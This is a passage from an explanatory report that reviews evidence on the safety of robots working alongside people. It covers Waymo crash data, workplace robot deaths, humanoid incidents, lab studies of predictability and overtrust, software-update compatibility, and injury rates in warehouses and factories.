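For crashes, Waymo does publish the exposure. Its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, according to the table from Waymo. The company compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash regardless of who was at fault. In its Waymo summary, the company puts the reduction in injury crashes at 82%, or 841 fewer crashes. The published reductions imply roughly these totals:

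| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Only deployment could have supplied this evidence. No test track has the mix of cyclists, delivery vans and impatient drivers that these cars met, and driving 271 million miles on one would have been impractical. The result for all injuries rests on too many crashes for chance to explain it. The result for serious injuries is less exact because it rests on only three crashes. That count is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is perfectly accurate.

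Peer-reviewed studies cover fewer miles but have similar results. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks and divided them into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96% and the reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries at 85%.

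In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human-driven vehicles overall. Compared with the newest human-driven vehicles, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). This second comparison addresses the objection that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark, because many people drive old cars without modern safety features. Using insurance claims also helps with underreporting, since people don't report all their minor crashes to the police.

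Other limits are harder to remove. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results don't extend to unmapped country roads. The results are also weaker evidence for some cities than for others. Atlanta contributed only 8.6 million of the miles. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes with serious injuries. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there would be about a 16% chance of seeing no such crashes in Atlanta.

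The total also mixes many software versions. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, a version that spent seven weeks on the road would cover about 27 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, we would expect 0.3 crashes with serious injuries over that distance. If a release tripled the rate, there would still be a 40% chance of seeing no such crashes before the next release replaced it. Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million death-free miles also assumes that the car stays the same throughout.

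Crash records can also miss a regression. The school-bus fault arose in a fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. It caused no collisions, so even perfect crash statistics wouldn't have revealed it. Waymo found it by monitoring what its cars did. An owner of warehouse robots who tracks only injuries could overlook a similar problem, such as an update that makes an arm pass closer to people.

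### Deaths involving older workplace robots

Robots have been used in workplaces for much longer than driverless cars have existed, but there is far less exposure data for them. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in national records of workplace deaths. About four in five involved stationary robots, and in a similar share the worker was struck by a robot moving under its own power. Many of those workers were doing maintenance on the robot at the time.

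Most of these deaths therefore involved traditional industrial machines. A fence protects people from such a robot until someone has to go inside to repair it, and then the main safeguard is to cut the power and make sure nobody can restore it. A robot arm can kill a technician who enters the fenced area while the motors have power, whether it follows a fixed program or a learned policy.

The count is very limited evidence about the policy itself, though. It ends in 2017, before learned policies became common in workplaces, and the deaths don't show how a robot would behave around people who share its space all day. Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year, but this isn't a measure of risk without the number of hours people spent near robots. With a steady number of deaths per year, the work would have become three times safer per hour if those hours tripled, or twice as dangerous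 if they halved.

### Humanoids in 2026

There is even less public evidence about humanoids. Mint mentions two mishaps that spread widely online. In one, a humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and in the other, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. Both show that humanoids can make dangerous movements near people. They don't show how often this happens, because people rarely share videos of robots operating normally. Both also happened at entertainment venues, where a robot's task and surroundings are very different from those in a factory.

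The makers say they know of no serious injuries, but this doesn't establish an injury rate either, because they don't give the number of robots or operating hours. Cages also kept many of these robots away from people. Agility's chief product officer at the time told Axios in May 2025 that humanoids had to stay in cages until they could safely interact with workers (*Why robots need fences*). According to Mint, Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory were still working inside a Plexiglas cage in mid-2026.

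In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start leaving their cages within 18 months, before the safety standards are ready. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in their systems for learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to such makers, so it benefits if they believe this. But the comparison with Waymo makes it plausible that humanoid makers are behind, because none of these accounts of humanoids gives the number of incidents per robot-hour.

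Even that number would be misleading if it included hours when nobody was within the robot's reach. Agility's previous model reportedly worked 65,000 hours. If people were within its reach for 2% of that time, it could have hit someone during only 1,300 of those hours. With no injuries in those 1,300 hours, the rate could still be as high as 2.3 per thousand hours near people, 50 times the limit that all 65,000 hours seem to support. If barriers kept everyone out of reach the whole time, the record contains no evidence about how often the robot would hit someone.

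A humanoid maker could avoid this by recording how long people were within the robot's reach, with a separate total for each software version and site. It would also need to count falls, unexpected contacts and emergency stops. These should happen much more often than serious injuries, so counting them should reveal a bad update sooner. Someone outside the company should be able to check descriptions of incidents against the robot's recordings, because the first account of an accident may leave out the most important part.

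## Laboratory experiments on people working beside unpredictable robots

Accident records contain little about how a robot affects people it doesn't injure. In a laboratory, an experimenter can make a robot more or less predictable and measure how fast the person beside it works, how tense they become and whether they do what the robot tells them.

*The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* (2017) reports that even in a shared task without a robot, people reacted faster when their partner's responses followed a predictable pattern. The effect was similar when a drawing of a hand replaced the partner, so subtle body language couldn't have caused it.

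### Movements that reveal the goal

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues distinguish two qualities a coworker may want in a robot's motion. A predictable motion matches what a person expects when they already know the goal. A legible motion lets a person who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. A merely functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything.

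Their model of the person watching assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. For each possible goal, it calculates how much extra effort the robot's path so far would represent compared with the most efficient path to that goal:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−extra effort for that goal)

Suppose a robot arm is equally likely to be reaching for either of two cups. The most efficient reach for the right-hand cup adds no effort if that cup is the goal, and early in the movement it might add only 0.4 if the goal is the left-hand one. The model then gives the right-hand cup a probability of 60%. If the arm swings wide to the right, the extra effort might be 0.3 for the right-hand cup and 2.3 for the left-hand one, which raises the probability to 88%. A legible motion is therefore slightly less efficient, but it makes the intended cup clear sooner.

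Dragan and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 18 people from the local community, who prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one it was reaching for and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with all three kinds of motion. In the most important tea order, the cups stood close together and far from the robot, which made the robot's goal hard to guess.

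Legible motion cut the time people needed to identify the cup by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. People were much slower with functional motion than with either of these. However, the researchers had generated several functional motions and picked the least legible, so an ordinary motion planner might not do as badly. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

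The time saved also didn't clearly shorten the whole job. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Some people guessed the right cup early and then looked back at the robot to check.

One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order each round. That person identified the cup it was reaching for almost at once, even with functional motion. Someone who knows a robot's routine may not need legible movements, at least until an update changes the routine.

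Participants' descriptions of the robot were less reliable than the timing measurements. They tended to rate the motion designed to be legible as more predictable than the one designed to be predictable, and some wrongly called the legible motion direct or efficient. In a follow-up, 16 people watched videos without having to coordinate with the robot, and they chose the predictable motion as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. When a coworker calls a robot predictable, they may only mean that it is easy to work with.

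Most training methods for learned policies don't measure either quality. Wang and colleagues rewarded their robots only for success, which is close to the functional standard.

### Speed, distance and strain

A person can coordinate well with a robot and still be tense the whole time. Kato and Arai, in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, measured physiological signs of stress in people doing assembly work with an industrial robot. Stress rose when the robot approached faster or came closer, and when the experimenters added voice guidance and a light pointer to written instructions. The voice and light explained the assembly work rather than the robot's next move, but the finding is a reason to test whether the lights and sounds on a robot like Digit 5 reassure people or add to their stress.

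Physiological measures need interpreting, because people also sweat when they concentrate or work hard. *Evaluation of Mental Stress caused by Cooperative Support of Robots* (Watanabe, Fujita and colleagues, 2009) therefore combined sweating rates with participants' own ratings.

Speed and predictability are easy to confuse because a fast robot also gives people less time to work out where it is going. *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* addresses both. According to the paper, robots adapt their speed and path to the situation, and companies had no conclusive evidence on how to set up shared work with them.

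Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, studied predictability separately from physical safety. They asked 48 people to judge a robot arm that either followed a fixed path or kept replanning its path to get more done. In both cases, a safety layer kept the robot far enough away or slow enough not to hurt anyone. People felt safer with the fixed path, at least when the robot didn't adjust its speed to their heart rate. Slowing down in response to heart rate reduced productivity without making people feel safer.

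Keeping the robot on a fixed path could also reduce productivity, so an owner may have to choose between output and the coworker's peace of mind. Amazon's change from a simple ranking rule to a learned one involves a similar choice. Even a safety layer that works perfectly doesn't remove the choice, because people respond to the movements they see, whatever has been proved about the brakes.

In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people preferred a large industrial robot that slowed gradually as it approached over one that approached faster and then slowed abruptly. A robot with a control barrier function, which can slow it gradually, is therefore probably easier to work beside than one with a Simplex monitor, which may not intervene until the robot has to brake.

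There is less evidence about startle and involuntary movement. With functional motion, many of Dragan and colleagues' participants looked surprised when the robot started moving, and some leaned back or reached around the arm in a curve, while others carried on as if nothing had happened. A person who jumps away from a robot could drop a heavy part or step in front of a forklift. Stress readings and comfort ratings don't measure that risk, so an experimenter would have to track where people's hands and feet go after an unexpected movement.

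### Trusting a robot that has just failed

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made some unusual requests. People who met the faulty robot rated it less reliable and trustworthy, but the faults seemed to have little effect on whether they did what it asked. The type of request mattered more, for example whether people could undo the action.

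These results are compatible, because a rating describes the robot, while a decision also depends on what is at stake. Let r be the person's estimate of the chance that the robot is right, g what they gain by complying if it is right, and ℓ what they lose if it is wrong. Complying is worthwhile if

r > ℓ / (g + ℓ)

Suppose an obvious error lowers someone's estimate that a robot's request is sound from 95% to 60%. If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the threshold for complying is 50%, and they should still comply. If the action is irreversible and the possible loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, and the error should change their decision. Salem and colleagues didn't test this formula, but it explains how trust can fall sharply while reliance stays the same.

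Paul Robinette and colleagues reported a more alarming case in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled as an emergency guide and controlled by a hidden researcher led volunteers to a meeting room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers completed a survey behind a closed door, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to enter.

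All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. With a group that small, up to about a fifth of similar people might still refuse, by the earlier calculation for clean records, but the failure clearly didn't deter most of them. This differs from complacency, where supervisors stop checking a machine that keeps working, because these 13 people had seen the robot fail minutes before.

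Robinette and colleagues also tried other kinds of failure, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them students. In one version, some people still followed the robot after an experimenter told them it had broken down. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Two of the experimenters reported in Communications of the ACM that, across the versions, 95% of people either followed the robot or stayed beside it.

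My formula-style explanation is less convincing here, because these people had a good alternative in the door they had come through.

Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody could or would program it to mislead people.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they weren't in real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. If so, workers facing a real fire might be more careful. But in the group's earlier virtual studies, where there was no danger, people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of danger may make people rely on a robot more, partly because doing so lets them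 hand over responsibility. In that case, the experiment could understate the problem, but it can't settle the question because nobody went through the same evacuation without smoke.

Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who suspected that it could be a bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway.

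Liking a robot is different again. In *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), people liked a social robot deliberately programmed with faults significantly more than the version without them, according to the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017). An owner who wants to know whether workers stand too close to a robot after an update should therefore measure the distance rather than send out a questionnaire about trust.

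### When an update moves the errors

People can work well with a fallible machine if they learn when it fails. An update that makes the machine more accurate may still do harm if it moves errors to cases where people have learned to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a decision aid rather than a robot.

Paid online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. A program called Marvin recommended an answer for each object and was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and neither gain nor lose money overall. Accepting every recommendation would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to discover a pattern in the errors, for instance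 that Marvin was always wrong about blue squares.

After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only the small blue squares, and these workers earned more after the update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, and they earned less than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

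Here is how that can happen, with invented proportions and the real payments. Out of 100 objects, suppose that the 20 blue squares are the ones Marvin gets wrong, and that a worker has learned to accept the other 80 recommendations. The update then fixes all the blue squares but gets 15 red circles wrong:

| Stage | Marvin right | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Earnings per 100 objects |
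|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Just after the update | 85 | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| After the worker learns the new pattern | 85 | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The worker eventually earns more after an update, but earns less at first. If learning the new pattern takes 20 objects, the worker earns 60 cents less on those than before the update. After that, the worker earns 0.2 cents more per object than before, so making up the loss takes another 300 objects. If updates like this arrive more often than every 320 objects, the worker never makes up the loss, even if each version of Marvin is more accurate than the last.

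The same thing could happen next to a robot arm. Suppose an arm swings across a coworker's side of the bench in 20 of every 100 movements, always when it carries a tall box, and the coworker has learned to pull their hands back for tall boxes. A new version swings across only 15 times, but when it carries flat boxes. It enters the coworker's space less often but surprises them much more. It is unknown whether people relearn a moving arm as quickly as they relearn a pattern of coloured shapes, and one mistake next to an arm could do far more harm than losing 16 cents.

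Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

For the blue squares and red circles, the compatibility score C is 65/80, or 81%. Real updates can score lower. The researchers trained programs on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then retrained them on 5,000. Overall performance improved every time, but average compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

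Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty to the usual training error L:

L + λ × (error on cases that the old version got right)

A larger λ protects more of what people have learned. In the tests, developers could at first increase compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. One variant trained the new version to imitate all the old one's answers, including its mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users and got a better trade-off between compatibility and performance on average, though the benefit varied greatly between users.

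This is harder to apply to a robot, because two movements can both succeed and still look completely different to the person working beside it. The penalty would have to cover changes in the arm's path as well as new failures, and someone would have to decide which changes a coworker would notice.

### When both sides adapt

Marvin stayed the same between updates, so workers had something stable to learn. A robot that learns continuously may adapt to its coworker while the coworker adapts to it, and the results can be worse than if only one adapted.

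Suppose a person and a robot keep reaching for the same side of a shared tray. After each clash, the robot switches sides with probability a and the person with probability b. They clash again if both switch or neither does:

P(another clash) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the robot and the person both always switch after a clash, they clash every time. If only the robot switches, they don't clash again, and if each switches half the time, they have an even chance of another clash. People would probably solve this simple problem by talking or noticing the pattern, but it illustrates why a robot that adapts faster isn't necessarily easier to work with. Keeping the robot's policy fixed for a stated period gives the coworker a chance to adapt first.

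Teams that include a machine may also gain less from practice. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams seemed to benefit more from repeated sessions than teams with a supposed AI member, which a human expert secretly controlled. The all-human teams also performed better, though there was no clear difference on easy tasks. This suggests that people's beliefs about a partner can affect how well they work with it, so a coworker might respond differently to the same robot after hearing that its software has changed.

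### Students, short sessions and scripted faults

Very few of the people in this research do the work it is meant to inform. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies of people working with collaborative robots, all but two of them conducted in laboratories. The studies identified 436 of the 1,031 participants as students or researchers and only 61 as workers, and did not specify the role of most of the others. Someone who has spent ten years beside industrial machines may be less nervous around a robot than a student, or much better at noticing when it behaves oddly.

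Sessions are usually short. Each of Dragan and colleagues' participants completed 16 tea orders, including practice, which a café worker might do in an hour. A session of that length can measure people's first reactions, but not whether they get used to an arm whose movements are hard to interpret or grow tired of it over months. Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023) came closer to working conditions by following people through whole shifts of repetitive assembly with a robot, using wearable sensors to track stress, mental workload and fatigue.

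Experimenters also can't ethically expose people to serious danger, and participants usually know this. Most of Dragan and colleagues' participants worked calmly while the arm moved erratically nearby. The researchers suspected that the laboratory had made participants trust the robot too much, so the result doesn't show that factory workers would or should do the same.

Researchers scripted the faults in these experiments. A researcher steered the evacuation robot in circles, and in *Human strategies for correcting ‘human-robot’ errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), actors played a trainee robot that made deliberate mistakes while people told it where to put clothes. Scripts give every participant the same experience, which makes comparisons fair. But the mistakes tend to be obvious and frequent, because an experimenter can't wait a week for one. A robot with a retrained policy might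 instead fail once in a thousand jobs, or begin to move slightly differently without failing.

An experimenter could imitate a robot that learns on the job more closely by saving two successive versions of a real policy. People would work with the first version until they stopped getting faster at identifying the robot's next move. The experimenter would then switch half of them to the second version and compare the two groups' reaction times, hand positions and errors. A safety layer would run throughout. The difference between the groups would measure how much the update disrupted the people beside the robot, and repeating the test over several days would show how long the disruption lasts.

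## Field studies, surveys and injury records from workplaces with robots

Over several months, workers adapt to a robot in ways that a one-hour experiment can't capture. They learn how it sounds when something is wrong, keep their carts out of its way and fix it at night without calling anyone. Some of these habits make the work safer, but others hide the robot's failures from the people who evaluate it.

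Very little of this evidence is about robots that learn. In the most detailed studies, the robots did programmed tasks or moved under a surgeon's direct control, and none of the studies was designed to observe workers as a robot's learned policy was updated. The studies show how people adapt to a machine that stays roughly the same, and we have to infer what would happen if it kept changing.

### The same robot on two wards

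TUG is a delivery robot that drives itself along hospital corridors, takes the lift and announces its arrival. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of staff in their normal surroundings at a hospital that used such a robot. Staff on the post-partum unit, which cares for women who have just given birth, made the robot part of their work, while staff on the medical units reacted very differently. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called the robot "my buddy", and reports that people on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

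The difference between wards seems to come from the work rather than the robot. Boinot reports in *A robot as a co-worker?* that the post-natal staff had fewer emergencies and less to do at once. They also had a maintenance worker who didn't have to move patients and was always there to load the linen. On busier wards, the robot couldn't recognise that people had more urgent things to do, so it became a burden.

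A trial on the post-natal ward would therefore have been a poor guide to the oncology ward. Counting deliveries might also have missed the difference between the wards, because a delivery can succeed even if a nurse has to leave a patient to unload it. The service also depended on the person who loaded the linen, and it could get worse if the hospital gave that person other duties, even if the robot stayed the same. The manufacturer, Aethon, used the findings to improve the robot's design, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison).

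People can also help a robot because they like it. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that delivered snacks in an office for four months. Each employee used it for two months. Employees worked its visits into their routines, and some became protective of it. If protecting a robot includes clearing its path or rescuing it when it gets stuck, its record will look better than it would among people who don't know it.

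### Listening for mistakes

Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, studied three American factories that had owned a Baxter robot for four to eight months. Baxter has two arms and a screen that shows a pair of eyes. At one factory it bagged medical cups, and at another it loaded plastic tubes into a machine. At the third, maintenance staff had taken it off the assembly line to retrain it for packing furniture parts. Sauppé spent seven days at the factories, and the study includes interviews with 17 people: eight maintenance workers, six managers and three operators. Most of what the study reports about working beside Baxter every day comes from the three operators.

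These operators had their own work to look at, so they monitored the robot by ear. Silence could mean that the whole station had stopped. The sound of parts landing in the wrong place could mean that one machine had stopped while Baxter carried on. One operator said, "I mostly listen," and no longer looked at the robot much.

This habit probably lowers risk, because the operator notices some failures sooner without having to look up. However, it only works for failures that make a noise or stop one the operator expects. A cracked cup may sound the same as a good one when it goes into the bag. An update could also change the robot's rhythm, so that the operator mistakes a working robot for a broken one or misses a real failure. The retraining at the third factory might have had this effect, but the robot wasn't yet back at work when Sauppé visited.

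Baxter's eyes follow its arms, which helps people see where a hand is about to go. One manager said this was especially useful for new employees, who often didn't know what the robot would do next. But the eyes are only a picture and can't see. A maintenance worker said they made Baxter seem smart, as if it knew what it was doing. Someone who thinks the eyes have seen them might stand too close. Sauppé and Mutlu warn designers about this kind of problem and advise them to match how safe a robot seems to how safe it is.

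Workers might also learn to ignore a robot's alarms. One operator complained that Baxter kept beeping, stopped when the operator turned to look and then started again. On a bad day this went on for eight hours. Experiences like this make people stop responding, but Sauppé and Mutlu don't report that the operator did. The experiments on supervisors provide better evidence that people ignore alarms. If factory workers do the same, the risk rises, and a log that counts alarms without recording responses wouldn't show that workers were ignoring them.

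### Changing the work to suit the robot

The companies that bought Baxter had seen it sense its surroundings in demonstrations, but maintenance staff struggled to make the sensing fast and reliable. They gradually arranged everything around the robot so that each part arrived in a predictable place, and used the sensing features less. One maintenance worker said that programming Baxter was easy and that the hard part was making everything around it precise.

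This workaround reduces failures by changing the robot's operating conditions instead of its program. It is sensible, but the resulting success rate applies only to stations with the same arrangement. A second factory that buys the robot because of that record may have to make the same changes first.

Giving the robot only the easier jobs has a similar effect. Suppose a robot succeeds with 98% of ordinary boxes and 60% of crushed ones, and a fifth of all boxes are crushed. If coworkers quietly pack the crushed boxes themselves, the robot's record shows 98%. If it had to pack everything, its success rate would be

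0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4%

If the robot learns on the job, this also affects its next version, because the training data would contain no crushed boxes, just as Amazon's early records contained few picks away from the centre of the package. The coworkers' help could therefore prevent the robot from learning the work they help with.

Robots in a semiconductor factory took silicon wafers from workers, loaded them into processing equipment and gave them back. Ten workers described the change in interviews of about an hour each. Before the robots arrived, many had feared for their jobs, and some had expected the machines to work entirely on their own. The company didn't cut staff, and attitudes improved. But the workers now had to think about where they left their carts and wait for the robots to finish.

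Keeping clear of a robot lowers the chance of a collision, as long as the robot stays in the space that people have learned to leave free. It can also move the risk elsewhere, for example if workers leave their carts in a walkway instead. If an update changes the robot's route, the old habit could put someone in its way.

The factory gave its workers only brief training in how to deal with small faults, and told them to call a technician for anything serious. At night there were no technicians, so the workers used the electronic manual and experimented. They also learned by watching each other. One worker estimated that 80% of what they knew about the robots was self-taught.

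This informal repair keeps production going, but it moves some of the risk to the person doing it. It can also hide failures. Suppose the robots stop 10 times a night, and workers fix 9 of the stoppages and report the other to a technician. An update then raises the number of stoppages to 20, but the workers have become better at repairs and fix 19. The technician still hears about one stoppage a night, so an evaluator who counts service calls would conclude that nothing had changed.

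Some failures may also go unreported because the workers felt that management hadn't asked for their opinion before installing the robots, and several enjoyed it when the robots went wrong. One said they had known about the problems anyway, but the company had to find out for itself. The head of the automation department chose who was interviewed, so workers with stronger objections may have been left out. The interviews also relied on memory, so they are better evidence of what workers found important than of how often anything happened.

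Knowledge that only a few people have is easy to lose. Cheon, Schneiders and Skov analysed 115 case studies of companies that use collaborative robots and interviewed 14 manufacturers and users. They found that a few supportive production workers played a key role when a company adopted the robots, and that work was divided into smaller tasks. *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work*, a study of Nordic workplaces, found that over time the robots made jobs more intense, added tasks and left fewer opportunities for spontaneous interaction. If workers learn about a robot's behaviour mainly from each other, fewer conversations could delay them in learning what an update has changed.

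### Trainees who watch instead of operating

Laboratory experiments are too short to test Bainbridge's point about skill loss, but a study of robotic surgery offers some evidence over a longer period. Over more than two years, Beane watched hundreds of operations at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others (*Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, 2018).

The robot in the study, da Vinci, doesn't make its own decisions. A surgeon controls its four arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so trainees get practice by assisting. With da Vinci, an expert can operate alone. The trainee either stands at the bedside clearing away smoke and fluids or sits at a second console waiting for a turn. When trainees get control, the surgeon often takes it back.

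Beane says in Masuda (2020), *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning*, that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery than in open surgery. At that rate, a trainee who would have had 200 hours in open surgery would get 10 to 20 hours with the robot.

A few trainees learned anyway, in ways that went against their profession's norms. Some specialised in robotic surgery while still at medical school and neglected their general training. Others spent long hours on simulators and watched recorded operations on YouTube. Many operated at the edge of their ability with little expert supervision, which gave them useful practice but probably exposed patients to some of the risk. Senior surgeons then gave more console time to the trainees who could already operate well, which left even less for the rest.

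All the trainees could legally perform robotic surgery when they finished, so the qualification did not distinguish those who had operated from those who had mostly watched. Beane studied training rather than patients' outcomes, so we can't tell from his findings how much harm this did. His findings also concern people who never gained a skill, whereas Bainbridge was mainly worried about experienced operators losing one.

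Both problems could affect people who supervise learning robots. In the 96-robot fleet, people corrected the robots only early in training, so an operator who joined later would get almost no practice at taking over. The researchers measured how well the robots packed phones but did not measure how well the operators could still correct them. Masuda reports that Beane has since started a study of workers in warehouses with AI-enabled robots, which may provide better evidence.

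### Injury rates where robots are common

Injury records cover far more people than any field study. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. They compared injury rates across commuting zones (areas where people live and work) with different levels of exposure to industrial robots. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8 fewer). In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75.

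The injury rate is

(number of injuries / hours worked) × 200,000

because 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year. The rate therefore doesn't fall just because a factory employs fewer people. But it can fall because the most dangerous jobs disappear. Take a factory where 20 people operate presses and have 20 injuries per 100 workers a year, while the other 80 people have 5 per 100. The overall rate is 8. If robots replace all the press operators, it drops to 5, although the remaining workers are exactly as safe as before.

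That would be a benefit of robots, but it wouldn't show that standing next to one is safe. The study can't separate the two effects because it measures robots by region, so a workplace with no robots counts as highly exposed if its region has many. The sample is also mostly larger workplaces in hazardous industries, and the safety regulator selected some of them because of their injury records. VoxDev describes a newer study of Chinese cities that also found that industrial robots improved workplace safety.

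Gihleb and colleagues found worse results for mental health. They used a national telephone survey in which adults reported on how many of the past 30 days their mental health, "including stress, depression, and problems with emotions", was not good. The survey had more than 400,000 respondents a year by 2011. The same increase in robots raised the number of bad days by 14.9% of the average. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5%, while suicides didn't change significantly.

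The survey covered adults in general, most of whom had probably never worked near an industrial robot, so its result isn't evidence that working beside one is stressful. Gihleb and colleagues think the result came from pressure on the job market and fear of losing work. German data fit that explanation, because robots there didn't cause large job losses and the researchers found no significant effect on mental health. Disability in Germany fell by 5% and physically intensive work by 4%.

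### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses are a better test of what happens to people who work with robots, because only some of the sites use robots. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data covered more than 140 warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

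George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains the two categories. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, make people miss work. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, and often lead to lighter duties instead. Whether the total goes up depends on how common each kind was to begin with. The following example uses invented starting rates with the measured changes:

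| Injuries per 100 workers | Traditional warehouse | Robotic warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Non-severe | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 8.0 | 8.3 |

With these percentages, the total rises if traditional sites have more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

Burtch and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If robotic sites normally have one more injury per 100 workers than traditional sites, but four more during a busy season, the gap has grown by three. Using this growth removes any constant difference between the sites, such as the age of the buildings. The third comparison subtracts the same calculation for another group, to remove a change that would have happened anyway. The method can't remove the effect of something else that changed only at the robotic sites at the same time.

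Warehouse robots can increase the pace of work. When they bring shelves to workers, the workers no longer have to walk, and the company can expect them to handle more items. George Mason University reports that expected pick rates at some robotic sites were two to three times as high. An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal, described by Carrier Management, reported that workers were expected to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. Burtch and colleagues conclude that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries, which was especially sharp during busy periods such as Prime Day. Consistent with this, workers at robotic sites wrote online that the work was less exhausting but more repetitive, and some described burnout or "zoning out".

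The faster pace is therefore an alternative to the explanation that the robots themselves are dangerous, but it is also one of the ways that robots can cause injuries. The distinction matters to an owner because a site could keep its robots and lower its targets. If the injury rates are per hour worked and workers handle two to three times as many items, non-severe injuries per item fell by 12% to 41%. A manager who tracks injuries per item would then see an improvement, even though each worker's chance of such an injury during a shift had risen by 77%.

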